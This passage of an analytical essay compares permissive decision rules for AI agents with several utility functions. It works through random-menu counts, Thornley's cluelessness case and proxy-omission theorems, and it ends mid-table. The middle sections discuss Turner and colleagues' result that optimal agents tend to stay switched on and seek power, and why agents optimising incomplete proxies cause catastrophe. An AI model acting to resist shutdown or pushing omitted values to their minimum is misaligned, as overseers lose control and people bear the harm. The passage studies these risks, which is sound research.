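Every rule still permits the best plan for livelihoods, and E-admissibility removes only plans in between. It permits about half as many plans as maximality from a menu of 1,000, and about a third as many from a menu of a million. The difference grows with more functions. According to *Central limit theorems for Gaussian polytopes*, the average number of corners for normal scores grows like (ln n)^((d−1)/2), where n is the number of plans and d the number of functions. For a fixed number of functions, the E-admissible count therefore grows roughly like the square root of the count under maximality.

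Unlike maximality, E-admissibility with averages depends on the distribution of the scores, because averaging uses their sizes. If the points are spread evenly over a disc, so that there is a smooth limit to what any plan can achieve, the number of corners grows like the cube root of n. E-admissibility then permits an average of about 9.5 plans out of 1,000 and 86 out of a million. But Majumdar and colleagues report Henri Carnal's 1970 result that for certain circular distributions the average number of corners levels off at four. A quarter of four edges is one, and one edge joins two plans, so the average number of E-admissible plans levels off at two, and moderate plans are almost never among them.

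### Functions that agree and functions that conflict

A plan's livelihood and wildlife scores need not be independent. Plans that are good for livelihoods might also tend to be good for wildlife, because competent planners do both jobs well, or they might tend to be bad for wildlife, because the two compete for the same land. If the scores are normally distributed, a correlation between −1 and 1 measures this tendency.

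Godrèche and Luck point out that stretching or skewing a cloud of points doesn't change which of them are corners. The average number of corners of the whole hull is therefore 11.5 or 17.2 at any correlation strictly between −1 and 1. The correlation does change the share of the edges that face towards some weighting of the two functions, which is one third at a correlation of −0.5, one quarter at 0 and one sixth at 0.5. The expected wildlife score of the best plan for livelihoods is the correlation multiplied by that plan's expected livelihoods score.

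| Correlation between the functions | E-admissible plans (averages too), of 1,000 and of a million | Lowest permitted wildlife score, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.8 and 2.2 | 2.9 and 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.9 and 3.9 | 1.6 and 2.4 |
| 0 | 3.9 and 5.3 | 0 and 0 |
| −0.5 | 4.8 and 6.7 | −1.6 and −2.4 |
| −0.9 | 5.9 and 8.4 | −2.9 and −4.4 |

The last column also holds for maximality, so the effect of a longer menu on the worst permitted plan depends on the sign of the correlation. As the agent finds more options, the worst permitted plan improves if the functions tend to agree, even though the permitted set grows, and gets worse if they tend to conflict. In this model, the argument that capability makes permissive rules more dangerous therefore holds when the functions tend to conflict but not when they tend to agree.

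Some goals conflict more strongly than any correlation short of −1 can represent. For example, a valley has a fixed area, so land used for farms can't be used for woodland. Suppose each plan's two scores are positive and add up to at most 1, and the plans are spread evenly over the resulting triangle. Maximality then permits about √(πn) − 1 plans, which happens to be the formula for interval dominance above. That is 55 of 1,000 plans and 1,771 of a million, compared with 7.5 and 14.4 when the scores are independent. *Multivariate records based on dominance* finds that, with d functions, the number of plans that no earlier plan dominates grows like n^(1−1/d), which is much faster than any power of ln n.

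If every plan uses all the land, the two scores add up to 1. A plan that is better for livelihoods is then worse for wildlife by the same amount, so no plan can dominate another. *Simple, efficient maxima-finding algorithms for multidimensional samples* (2009) uses this case, in which every point is a Pareto point, to test its method for finding such points. This is the worst case for the opposing claim, because maximality permits every plan however long the menu is, and further search never rules any out.

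### Large numbers of functions

With enough functions, dominance can rule out very few plans even when the functions don't conflict. A random plan has a 1/2 chance of beating another on any one function, so its chance of beating it on all d independent functions is 1/2^d. With 20 functions, that chance is 1 in 1,048,576. A menu of 1,000 plans has 999,000 ordered pairs, so on average the whole menu contains only about one case of dominance.

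Ilienko and Jin prove that the change is sharp. For a menu of n plans, the threshold is 2 ln n / ln 2 functions (about 2.885 ln n), which is about 20 functions for 1,000 plans and 40 for a million. Well below the threshold, the number of dominated plans grows without limit as the menu grows, while well above it there are almost certainly none. Near the threshold, the number of dominated plans follows a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of rare events, and each dominated plan almost certainly has only one rival that dominates it.

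A designer who wants to respect many people's values could easily admit 20 functions. If they were independent, maximality would exclude only about one plan from a menu of 1,000, and the agent could choose almost anything. In practice people's values overlap, so 20 people's functions may behave more like three or four independent ones. Even with 20 independent functions, exclusions become common once the menu is much larger than 1,000 plans, provided the set of functions stays fixed. But if developers admit more functions as the agent becomes more capable, doubling the number of functions is enough to offset squaring the number of plans.

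### Permuting the utility function instead

Another way to count is to keep the menu fixed and vary the utility function. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) do this in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* to examine the old worry that AI agents with very different goals would all find it useful to stay switched on and gather resources. Critics had replied that this worry attributes human drives to machines. Turner and colleagues model an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each, and they ask how many reward functions make a given first move optimal.

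Suppose a delivery robot can shut down at its depot, or stay on and drive to either the north town or the south town. A utility function gives one of these three outcomes a score of 10, another 5 and the last 0, so there are six possible functions. Shutting down scores 10 in two of them, and one of the towns scores 10 in the other four. Staying on is therefore the best first move for two thirds of the functions.

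The proof works by swapping scores. If a function gives shutting down the highest score, swapping that score with the north town's produces a function on which driving north is best, and swapping it with the south town's produces one on which driving south is best. Each function on which shutting down is best therefore has two counterparts on which staying on is best. The argument doesn't depend on the numbers 10, 5 and 0, but it needs a symmetry in the environment: the outcomes the robot can reach by staying on must include a copy of those it can reach by shutting down. Turner and colleagues prove that such symmetries exist in many environments where someone can shut the agent down or destroy it.

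They also define power as the agent's average ability to achieve its goal across a range of reward functions. If each outcome's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent with one reachable outcome can expect a reward of 1/2, and an agent that can choose between two can expect 2/3. Staying on gives the robot more power in this sense and is also optimal for more reward functions.

### What permutations imply for permissive rules

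If all six functions are admissible, perhaps because the designer knows nothing about what people want, each outcome ranks first on two of them. E-admissibility therefore permits all three outcomes, as do maximality and interval dominance. The same happens with any number of outcomes if the admissible set is closed under permutation, meaning that every rearrangement of a member's scores is also a member. Each outcome then ranks first on some function, so the rules permit the entire menu, including its worst outcomes.

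Adding weighted averages to the set doesn't help rule out outcomes. The equal average of all the permutations gives every outcome the same score, so every outcome and every lottery over outcomes ties for first place. A set of values that treats all outcomes alike can't rule anything out. To exclude an outcome, the designer has to admit only functions that agree about it to some extent. For example, if every admissible function ranks flooding the north town below shutting down, then none of the three kinds of set is still permutation-closed, and maximality excludes the flood whenever shutting down is available.

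The two-thirds figure doesn't affect what the rules permit, because an outcome is E-admissible if at least one function ranks it first. A permissive rule lets the robot shut down even if it could drive to any of 500 towns instead. A robot that maximises one function has to stay on for 500 of every 501 ways of choosing which outcome gets the top score.

But the figure does affect which permitted option the robot is likely to choose. If the robot picks one of the admissible functions at random and maximises it, it will shut down a third of the time when there are two towns and one time in 501 when there are 500. As the menu grows, shutting down remains permitted but becomes very unlikely. With the same permitted options, a robot that shuts down whenever the rule permits it would shut down every time.

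Turner and colleagues call a course of action non-dominated if some reward function makes it strictly better than all the others. This notion of dominance is closer to E-admissibility than to maximality. In one of their examples, an agent can stay in either of two states or alternate between them forever. Alternating is never uniquely best, because staying in the state with the higher reward is at least as good. A permissive rule that allows ties would still permit alternating if one of the agent's admissible reward functions makes the two states equally good.

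### Objections to the power-seeking count

The same two-to-one ratio appears for a robot that always chooses the outcome with the lowest score, since one of the towns gets the 0 in four of the six assignments. So we can learn little about intelligence or good planning from the count, which mostly reflects that two of the three outcomes are towns. Dividing the depot into twenty parking spaces, each with its own score, would make most functions favour shutting down.

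In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow tests Nick Bostrom's related thesis that a wide range of ends have common means, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. Gallow imagines an agent whose desire for each possible world is drawn independently at random from a symmetric distribution. Given any two acts, such an agent is as likely to prefer the first as the second. This doesn't contradict Turner and colleagues, as the robot example shows. Shutting down beats driving north in three of the six assignments and beats driving south in three, but it beats both in only two.

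Gallow does find that random desires favour choices that give the agent more choices later, which agrees with Turner and colleagues. They also favour choices that protect the agent's present desires and choices that leave less to chance. Leaving less to chance is favoured because an act that could lead to many different worlds gets an average of their scores, and averages are rarely very high. Suppose the robot can shut down, drive to a known town or board a bus that will take it to one of two other towns at random. If the outcomes have independent normal scores, the bus is best about 30% of the time and each of the other acts about 35%. Staying on helps the robot only to the extent that it can control where it goes.

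These tendencies can favor opposite choices. Discussing a draft of the paper online, Gallow admits to having no idea which would prevail in a particular decision. The paper concludes that they support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. It finds no tendency towards the other means on Bostrom's list, which include acquiring resources and self-improvement. Gallow says the natural place to object is the paper's probability distribution over desires, and asks critics which distribution they would use instead. The same question applies to Turner and colleagues, because permuting a function gives equal weight to every assignment of its scores to outcomes.

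Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's thesis also needs an account of what it means for an act to promote a goal. Staying on makes it possible for the robot to reach the north town, but achieves nothing towards that goal if the robot then drives south. Turner and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the agent will act optimally at every later step, which is a stronger assumption than anything known about trained systems supports. They present their theorems as results about optimal behaviour, expect later work to extend them to learned behaviour, and make no claim about when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible.

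### How far random menus resemble real ones

Real planners start from a plan that works and vary it, rather than drawing plans at random. This produces clusters of similar plans, and planners also stop looking in directions that seem unpromising. The share of undominated options on such a menu can be almost anything. To test their algorithms, Nakharutai and colleagues built menus of 16, 64 and 256 random bets. By shifting each bet's payoffs up or down by a chosen constant, they could set the number of undominated (maximal) bets anywhere from one to the whole menu. A search that raises all scores together would produce menus with few permitted options, while a search along a fixed trade-off would produce menus with many.

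*Pareto Optimal Solutions for Smoothed Analysts* (2010) studies more structured menus, in which each option is a plan made up of separate decisions. Random noise affects the scores, and plans that share decisions have related scores. For comparison, 20 yes-or-no decisions generate about a million plans, and if those plans had independent scores on two functions, maximality would permit about 14 of them. With 40 decisions, it would permit about 28 of a trillion. More generally, with independent scores on d + 1 functions, the count grows like m^d, where m is the number of decisions. The paper leaves open whether structured menus have at least as many undominated options, but describes this as likely. If so, slow growth in the count is not limited to fully random menus, although the result would still depend on the noise.

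Like the menus, the functions are not random. Training and human judgement heavily favour some functions over others, and nobody would admit a function that swaps the scores of a good harvest and a poisoned river. Excluding such functions breaks the symmetry on which the permutation count depends. It also tends to make the remaining functions agree about familiar plans. They may not agree about plans unlike any that people have judged, and the table of correlations shows how much the result depends on whether they do. Functions with a correlation of 0.5 on ordinary plans and −0.5 on radical ones would support the opposing claim for short menus and the argument against permissive rules for long ones.

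## Two risky bets and a safe option

In the valley with seven plans, E-admissibility excluded a moderate plan, B, and a lottery between A and F beat B on both functions. In an August 2026 essay, the philosopher Elliott Thornley used the same mechanism to argue that some cautious choices are wrong. (Thornley has also proposed using incomplete preferences to design AI agents that don't resist shutdown.) The essay came first of 76 entries in the Effective Altruism Forum's Cluelessness Critiques Competition (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*).

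In this debate, people are clueless if they can't tell which of two actions has better consequences overall, mainly because the effects continue for centuries. The competition invited replies to Anthony DiGiovanni, one of its judges, who argues that an impartial comparison of consequences never justifies preferring one action to another. He represents a clueless person's beliefs with a set of probabilities and holds that she may prefer one action to another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability in the set. Maximality uses the same comparison.

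### The case and the coin toss

Thornley imagines a claim, X, that we know so little about that its probability could be anything from below 0.01 to above 0.99. We can choose a bet that saves 100 lives if X is true, a bet that saves 100 lives if X is false, or a safe option that saves one life for sure. The table shows the expected number of lives saved by each option at three probabilities of X. It also includes a fourth option, which is to toss a coin to choose between the two bets.

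| Option | X has probability 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet that X is true | 0.5 | 50 | 99.5 |
| Bet that X is false | 99.5 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Save one life for sure | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a fair coin between the bets | 50 | 50 | 50 |

As in the earlier coin example, each probability acts as one admissible utility function. The case could equally be about values. The two bets would then be the quarry and the closure from the first valley, the safe option would be a very poor compromise, and the probability of X would be the weight on livelihoods.

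Whatever the probability of X, at least one of the bets is worth 50 lives or more, so the safe option is never the best choice and E-admissibility excludes it. Without the coin toss, maximality permits the safe option because neither bet beats it at every probability. The safe option beats the bet on X when the probability of X is below 0.01, and it beats the bet against X when that probability is above 0.99.

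The coin toss does beat the safe option whatever the probability of X, because half of one bet's value plus half of the other's always comes to 50 lives. Once the toss is available, maximality also excludes the safe option. A biased coin would work too, as long as its chance of heads is between 1% and 99%, even if the probability of X could be as low as 0% or as high as 100%.

Thornley uses this case to argue against DiGiovanni. Even without a coin, he finds it morally wrong to save one life when, on every probability, one bet or the other would save at least 50 in expectation. With a coin, he can appeal to DiGiovanni's own standard, which justifies preferring the toss because it has the higher expected value on every probability. From this he derives a partial rule for clueless people, on which it is wrong to choose an option that isn't best on any probability and permissible to choose one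 that is uniquely best on some probability. The rule doesn't cover options that sometimes tie for best but are never uniquely best.

### When the two rules coincide

Pearce's theorem (Lemma 3 of his 1984 paper) is the general result behind the coin toss, and it also explains why B is excluded. *Dominance and Optimality* (Cheng and Börgers, 2023) proves a version that covers utility functions as well as probabilities.

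The proof compares each bet with the safe option. If p is the probability of X, the bet on X leads the safe option by 100p − 1 expected lives, and the bet against X leads it by 99 − 100p. The safe option can be best only if neither lead is positive. But the two leads add up to 98, so at least one is positive at every probability. An even lottery between the bets leads the safe option by the average of the two leads, which is 49.

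If the safe option saved 60 lives instead, the leads would be 100p − 60 and 40 − 100p. Both equal −10 when p is 0.5, so the safe option comes first at that probability, and no lottery between the bets can beat it there. Cheng and Börgers show that either an option comes first at some probability or some lottery over its rivals beats it at every probability, but never both. They plot the leads at each probability as a point, with one axis for each rival. If the points never enter the region where no lead is positive, a straight boundary separates them from it, and the slope of the boundary gives each rival's chance in the lottery.

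The result requires a finite menu, a convex and compact set of probabilities or utility functions (compact roughly means bounded and including its own edges), and a score for each lottery equal to the probability-weighted average of its options' scores. Then, if the agent can also choose any lottery over the original options, maximality and E-admissibility permit the same ones from the original menu. Troffaes, who takes the maximality rule from Walley, says that the two rules agree on menus that include all lotteries and on menus of only two options. In his coin example, maximality permitted option 5, a sure 2.35, although no probability in the set made it the best option. A lottery with a 20% chance of option 2 and an 80% chance of option 3 has an expected payoff of 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails, so it beats option 5.

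It matters whether the set of admissible probabilities is convex. Suppose it contains only 0.005 and 0.995, and the safe option saves 60 lives. At each probability, one bet or the other is expected to save 99.5 lives, so E-admissibility excludes the safe option. But no lottery between the bets is expected to save more than 50 lives at both probabilities, so maximality permits the safe option even when the agent can randomize.

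Cheng and Börgers also apply the result to a group of people, treating each person's utility as one of the functions. If no lottery over the alternatives would make everyone better off than a policy does, that policy maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. In the case where E-admissibility excluded George and Tony's phased withdrawal, both men would rather toss a coin between staying and leaving immediately.

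### Changing the payoffs

The safe option in Thornley's case is very weak because it saves one life, while a bet could save 100. If the safe option saved c lives instead, it would rank first at probabilities between 1 − c/100 and c/100. No such probabilities exist if c is below 50.

| Lives saved by the safe option | Probabilities at which it comes first |
|---|---|
| 1 | none |
| 49 | none |
| 50 | 0.5 only, tied with both bets |
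| 60 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 90 | 0.1 to 0.9 |

E-admissibility permits the safe option when it is worth at least 50 lives. It also permits both bets in every row, because each is worth 99.5 lives at one end of the range.

The bets are also mild, since a lost bet kills nobody. If a lost bet instead kills 1,000 people, the bet on X is worth 1,100p − 1,000 lives and the bet against X is worth 100 − 1,100p. The safe option, which still saves one life, is best at probabilities between 0.09 and 0.91, so E-admissibility permits it. One of the bets is best outside those limits, so both rules also permit the bets, even though each has an expected loss of more than 990 lives at the other end of the full range of probabilities.

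A loss much smaller than 1,000 lives is enough to make the safe option permissible. If a win saves 100 lives and a loss takes L, the coin toss has an expected value of (100 − L)/2 lives, which falls to the safe option's value of 1 when L is 98. Once the possible losses are about as large as the possible gains, a lottery between the bets is no longer better than the safe option.

Larger prizes reverse this. If a win saves 1,200 lives and a loss still takes 1,000, the coin toss saves 100 lives on average, and E-admissibility excludes the safe option while permitting two potentially disastrous bets. This can happen however high the stakes are. With a win of 1,000,003 lives and a loss of 1,000,000, the coin toss saves 1.5 lives on average, which is enough to exclude an option that saves one for sure. An agent that became able to take larger gambles could therefore no longer be permitted to choose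 the cautious option, even if the gambles were only slightly better than fair. Maximality would still permit the cautious option if the agent could not randomise, but computers can randomise easily.

Better information would have the opposite effect. Suppose a win saves 100 lives, a loss causes 1,000 deaths, and research narrows the probability of X to between 0.2 and 0.8. Betting either on or against X would then lose at least 120 lives in expectation, so the safe option dominates both bets. A more capable agent may be better at forecasting as well as at finding new options, and better forecasts would remove some extreme options from the permitted set. Better forecasts wouldn't narrow the range if it represented a conflict of values, because forecasting can't determine how much wildlife is worth.

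An agent can also go wrong by randomising among permitted options. When a losing bet loses 1,000 lives, a coin toss between the two bets loses 450 lives on average at every probability, so the safe option dominates the toss even though both rules permit each bet. A milder case came up in the discussion of Thornley's essay. If the safe option saves 60 lives, each bet is the single best option at some probability, but the safe option dominates an even lottery between them. An agent that always picks at random from its permitted set may therefore follow a policy that the same rule forbids.

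### Finding options that come first

Thornley wants a rule that people can follow. He suggests finding an option that comes first by naming the single probability you would give if forced to, then choosing the option with the highest expected value. If several options tie, a tiny change to the probability will usually break the tie.

He proposed identifying options that never come first by comparing an option with slight variations on it. His example is a $5 donation to the Make-A-Wish Foundation when donations of $4.99 and $5.01 are also available. He doubted that reflecting on our present evidence could convince us that $5 does more good than either, since that would require a threshold at exactly $5. He concluded that the $5 donation does not come first under any probability assignment, and that some lottery over other actions dominates it.

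A commenter objected that the same reasoning would exclude any donation to any charity. Thornley replied that with a finite number of options, one must come first on each probability, so the test can't exclude everything. He thought extreme actions, such as giving away all your money, would be the easiest to identify as coming first, because you may have reason to believe that giving everything does more good than giving slightly less, and you can't give more. But he conceded that very fine distinctions between options might exclude even these actions, because you would have no reason to think giving everything now was better than giving it a millisecond earlier or later.

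"Extreme" here means at the end of a range, so an extreme option, such as giving away all your money, need not score badly on any probability. But if extreme options are the easiest to certify as permissible under E-admissibility, an agent that wants to be sure of obeying the rule has a reason to choose them.

How often moderate options are best depends on whether returns diminish. Suppose the agent can divide a budget between the bet on X and the bet against it. If each bet pays in proportion to its share of the budget, an even split saves 50 lives for sure. It is best only when the probability of X is exactly 0.5, where it ties with every other split. If returns diminish so that a winning bet given a share s of the budget saves 100√s lives, an even split saves about 71 lives for sure and is the single best option at a probability of 0.5. At 0.6, the best option is to put about 69% of the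 budget on X. Nearly every split is best at some probability, so E-admissibility permits nearly all of them, including the moderate ones.

Another commenter found a flaw in the test, and Thornley accepted the correction. To exclude the $5 donation, he needed to show that it is worse than some other action on every probability. He had argued only that it is never better than both of its neighbours. If a cent makes no difference, all three could be equally good, and the $5 donation could tie for best.

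Thornley explained that he had been relying on a more technical claim, that if an option never comes first alone, and sometimes doesn't come first at all, then some lottery does at least as well on every probability and better on at least one. A safe option worth exactly 50 lives is a counterexample. It ties with both bets at a probability of 0.5 and is worse than one of them at every other probability, but no lottery between the bets improves on it in this way. Cheng and Börgers call an option redundant if some lottery over the others matches it exactly on every probability, as the coin toss matches a sure 50 lives. They prove that an option comes first alone at some probability if it is not redundant and no lottery improves on it. A redundant option isn't necessarily bad. A $5 donation is redundant if the good it does is proportional to the amount, because it is then worth exactly the average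 of $4.99 and $5.01.

Without the test, Thornley must ask directly whether an action could ever come first, or joint first, among all the available options after reflection. He still thinks the $5 donation could not, but admits that this question is much harder to answer than the comparison with slight variants.

### Objections to excluding the safe option

In a comment that Aldred and Tremlett reproduce, Jesse Clifton, another of the judges, says that being the best action on some admissible probability is "a very thin form of support", because the same action may look terrible on others. His example is a person deciding whether to keep working at a relatively responsible AI company. Staying might be best on one admissible probability but terrible on another, on which it would be better to leave and campaign for a pause in AI development.

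In the discussion of the essay, Clifton imagined a choice between three options. The first is great by the standards of common-sense morality but doesn't have the best expected consequences on any probability. Each of the other two has the best expected consequences on one probability and terrible ones on the probability that favours its rival, and neither has much to recommend it by common-sense standards. Clifton thinks the first option should at least be permissible. Thornley replies that it can be, because his rule concerns only the impartial comparison of consequences, and other moral considerations may override it. Similarly, it may be permissible to refuse to push someone in front of a trolley even though pushing would save five people.

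The numbers above limit how often Clifton's case can arise. If the admissible set is convex and the two risky options lose far more when they fail than they gain when they succeed, a lottery between them is bad, and a harmless moderate option will rank first at some intermediate probability. His case needs risky options with gains about as large as their losses, a moderate option that does badly itself, or a set without intermediate probabilities. The 1,200-life bets have gains about as large as their losses, and in that case Thornley's rule excludes the harmless option unless some other moral consideration makes it permissible.

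Clifton also objects to requiring a preference for the coin toss. Before the toss, we are supposed to prefer it to saving one life for sure. Afterwards, we hold one of the two bets, and by DiGiovanni's standard we don't prefer either bet to saving one life. We know in advance that the preference will disappear however the coin lands. This is a form of dynamic inconsistency, in which a plan that seemed better at first no longer seems better once we have carried out part of it. Clifton would like a version of the dominance rule without this feature, but says he doesn't have one.

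Thornley doubts that it is always wrong to prefer a lottery to an option when you don't prefer either of the lottery's prizes to that option. Suppose you can benefit either Amy or Bobby. You may be indifferent between the two and still prefer tossing a coin to choosing Bobby, because the coin is fairer. But this example depends on fairness, and saving one life for sure isn't unfair. Thornley also points out a stranger implication of his own principles. A lottery with a 97% chance of saving nobody and a 1.5% chance of each bet saves 1.5 lives in expectation on every probability, so it dominates saving one life for sure. Ordinary expected-value maximisation gives the same verdict, so people who dislike it may be objecting to long shots in general rather than to sets of probabilities.

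Adding probability functions to the set can block the preference for the toss. One such function gives X a probability of 0.005 if the coin lands heads and 0.995 if it lands tails. On this function, an agent that bets on X after heads and against it after tails would nearly always lose, so the toss would be worth only half a life and would no longer dominate the safe option. Thornley replies that no amount of reflection would lead us to believe that an ordinary coin is connected to X in this way, so it is hard to see why such a function should affect what we may do. A defender could treat the added functions as a way to keep choices consistent over time rather than as beliefs. But larger sets permit more options, which is a drawback if the worry is that the rules already permit too much.

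Another objection, similar to Bradley's complaint about larger menus, is that a lottery should count only if the agent has it in mind. One commenter argued that an agent who has never thought of a dominating lottery, and doesn't expect to find one, does nothing wrong by choosing the safe option. In Thornley's counterexample, you have options A and B, and neither dominates the other. You remember once finding a third option that dominated B but not A, but you have forgotten what it was. Choosing B still seems wrong. The commenter agreed about the example but thought the intuition depends on assuming that you choose from the same fixed menu both times you deliberate.

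If lotteries count only once the agent has found them, which options it may choose depends on how well it can search. The dominating lottery may be complicated, with small chances of many different actions. A weak agent may never find it, and so may keep its moderate options under maximality. A stronger agent will find more of these lotteries and lose more of its moderate options, until it permits only what E-admissibility permits. Thornley advises choosing an option that is uniquely best on at least one evaluation, and doesn't tell people to look for the lottery or choose it. A lottery is never uniquely best, because it can't beat the best of its own prizes.

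The commenters also disputed how close this brings us to ordinary maximisation. Thornley had written that clueless people should pick a probability and maximise expected value using it. But an ordinary maximiser has to use the same probability every time, while a person following Thornley's rule can use one today and another tomorrow. Thornley agreed that he may have overstated the similarity.

### How much maximality permits

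The opposite complaint is that maximality excludes too little. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, compares two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes insecticide-treated bed nets at about $4.50 each, and the charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that saving a young child's life this way costs about $4,500. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on an average wish. Mogensen argues that maximality permits a donation to either, even though the choice looks easy for anyone who wants to do the most good.

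Mogensen argues that nearly all of the difference in expected value between the donations comes from their effects on the distant future, about which the evidence is ambiguous. Saving children might increase the population or reduce it by leading parents to have fewer children, and studies disagree about the size of the effect. A larger population could strain the environment or speed up innovation. Either could slightly change the risk of human extinction, and when so many future lives are at stake, a change of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point could outweigh every child saved. He concludes that a reasonable set of probabilities will include at least one that favours Make-A-Wish. He admits that he can't prove this and relies on the intuition that our evidence is too weak to rule it out.

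E-admissibility gives the same verdict, because the two rules always agree when there are only two options. They can disagree when there are other ways to use the money. Thornley tried to show, with his claim about the $5 donation, that giving to Make-A-Wish is impermissible when all the options are considered. That claim now rests on his judgement that no reasonable assignment of probabilities would rank Make-A-Wish first. Mogensen accepts that a third charity might dominate Make-A-Wish without dominating the Against Malaria Foundation, but he expects comparisons between Make-A-Wish and other leading health charities to have the same result as this one.

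Two options are enough to produce this kind of permissiveness if the set of probabilities is wide and the stakes are high. The same reasoning would permit many drastic plans, since it is hard to be sure that the distant effects of any drastic plan are bad. *The Learning Trap*, another reply to DiGiovanni, similarly concludes that, on a permissive reading, clueless people may pursue any ambitious project that no other option dominates.

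Maximality can permit an option that isn't best under any of the probabilities, and Mogensen considers this its most important fault. He still thinks maximality may be preferable to E-admissibility, partly because of an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather win $100 if a ball drawn from it is red than if it is black, but would rather win $100 if it is black or yellow than if it is red or yellow. In both cases they prefer the bet with known odds. No single probability for black supports both preferences, so E-admissibility can't accommodate them, whereas maximality can.

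Ellsberg's case has the same structure as Thornley's. The two bets with known odds are together worth $100 in expectation, whatever the mix of black and yellow. Betting on red and then on red or yellow is worth anything from about $67 to $133, depending on the mix, and so is betting on black and then on black or yellow. A coin toss between these two risky plans is also worth $100 whatever the mix. If you would pay a dollar extra for the known odds, the toss dominates your plan, just as a toss dominated the safe option in Thornley's case. Anyone who thinks it reasonable to pay for known odds should therefore be reluctant to let lotteries rule out cautious options.

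However, maximality has trouble with sequences of choices. Mogensen describes a problem from the philosopher Adam Elga. One bet pays $15 if a claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, and a second bet, offered immediately afterwards, does the reverse. Accepting both guarantees $5. But if the agent's range of probabilities for the claim extends below 0.4 and above 0.6, maximality permits the agent to refuse each bet in turn and miss the guaranteed $5. E-admissibility has the same problem.

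With extreme options, the result can be a sure loss. Suppose an agent can either save one life or bet on X on Monday, and either save one life or bet against X on Tuesday. A winning bet saves 100 lives, and a losing bet results in 1,000 deaths. Both rules permit the bet on each day. An agent that takes both bets has a net loss of 900 lives whether X is true or false, when it could have saved two. If it compares whole plans on Monday, it will see that saving one life each day dominates taking both bets. But if it has already taken Monday's bet, both rules still permit Tuesday's.

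Magnus Vinding's *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* objects that, under maximality, a single probability can overturn a comparison that all the others support, and it proposes graded comparisons instead. A comment on that essay defends maximality as a rule for judging only which options have better consequences, considered impartially, and not what is permissible in general. For example, we don't need to know the long-run effects of kicking a puppy to know that we shouldn't do it. An agent that used maximality in this way would need separate reasons to rule out extreme options.

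## Proxies that each leave something out

Nobody can list everything that people care about, so any utility function a designer writes down will leave something out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when such an omission makes optimising the function harmful. They consider an agent with one incomplete proxy. Under a permissive rule the agent may have several, and a value missing from one may appear in another.

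### The omitted-attribute theorem

In the model, a person's utility rises with each of several attributes of the world, such as jobs, wildlife and health. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum value. The person gives a robot a proxy that includes only some of the attributes and rises with each of those. The robot then changes the world step by step, moving the proxy towards its highest feasible value.

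Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. If some wildlife remained above the minimum, the robot could give up a little of it, use the freed resources for jobs and score higher, so it would not have stopped there. The proof assumes that lowering any attribute frees resources for the others, but real attributes sometimes support each other. If crops needed pollination, a robot maximizing farm income would protect bees even though its proxy left them out.

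The minimum may be harmless. A further theorem gives the conditions under which optimising any such proxy eventually pushes utility below whatever level one cares to name:

- For every utility level, the set of feasible states at or above that level is compact. Loosely, if the world changes too much in any direction, it becomes either impossible or worse than that level.
- The minimum of at least one omitted attribute is low enough.

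If the compactness condition fails, the robot can fully optimise some incomplete proxy while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level. Diminishing returns satisfy the condition if utility and resource costs are both sums over attributes, the benefit of spending a little more on an attribute shrinks towards zero as the attribute rises, and the cost of raising it never becomes negligible.

For example, suppose an attribute at level x contributes 1 − e^(−x) to utility. Raising it from zero can never add more than 1, but lowering it can do unlimited harm. Jobs, wildlife and health share a budget of 3 and start at 1 each, which gives a total utility of about 1.9. The robot's proxy omits wildlife. If wildlife can't fall below 0, the robot moves jobs and health to 1.5 each, and utility drops to about 1.6. If wildlife can fall to −5, and lowering it below 0 continues to free resources, the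 robot moves jobs and health to 4 each. The proxy is then about 0.7 higher than at the start, but utility has fallen to about −145.

Optimising an incomplete proxy can help at first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulate a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but include only the first two in the proxy. Total utility rises, levels off and then drops below where it started. The same happens whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

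*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about capability. In its model, a capable enough agent that maximises expected proxy reward causes a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. But if the designer limits the agent's capabilities enough, some proxy improves on present performance, however little information the designer can supply. The paper calls this Goldilocks' law.

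### Three incomplete proxies and one budget

Suppose a council divides a budget T between jobs, wildlife and health, spending a, b and c on them. It admits three utility functions, and each omits one attribute:

- √b + √c omits jobs.
- √a + √c omits wildlife.
- √a + √b omits health.

The square roots give each attribute diminishing returns, since quadrupling the amount allocated to it only doubles its contribution. The table gives the scores for four ways to split a budget of 120.

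| Split (jobs, wildlife, health) | Score omitting jobs | Score omitting wildlife | Score omitting health | Rules that permit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 60, 60 | 15.5 | 7.7 | 7.7 | all three |
| 40, 40, 40 | 12.6 | 12.6 | 12.6 | maximality and interval dominance |
| 80, 20, 20 | 8.9 | 13.4 | 13.4 | maximality and interval dominance |
| 100, 10, 10 | 6.3 | 13.2 | 13.2 | interval dominance only |

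A function that omits jobs is highest when jobs get nothing and the other two attributes get half the budget each. With only these three functions, E-admissibility therefore permits only three splits, each giving one attribute nothing.

Maximality permits the equal split. A split that beat it on all three functions would also beat it on their sum, 2(√a + √b + √c), and the equal split maximizes that sum. The equal split also becomes E-admissible once weighted averages of the functions are admissible, because it ranks first when all three have equal weight. The two rules then agree on every split in this example, even without lotteries, because moving money between attributes can replace a coin toss. They permit any split of the full budget in which the largest root is no greater than the sum of the other two. One attribute can therefore receive at most two thirds of the money, so the rules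 permit 80, 20, 20 but not 100, 10, 10.

How much harm an extreme split does depends on what is truly valuable, which none of the three functions fully captures.

| True value | Equal split of 120 | Extreme split of 120 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b + c | 120 | 120 | none |
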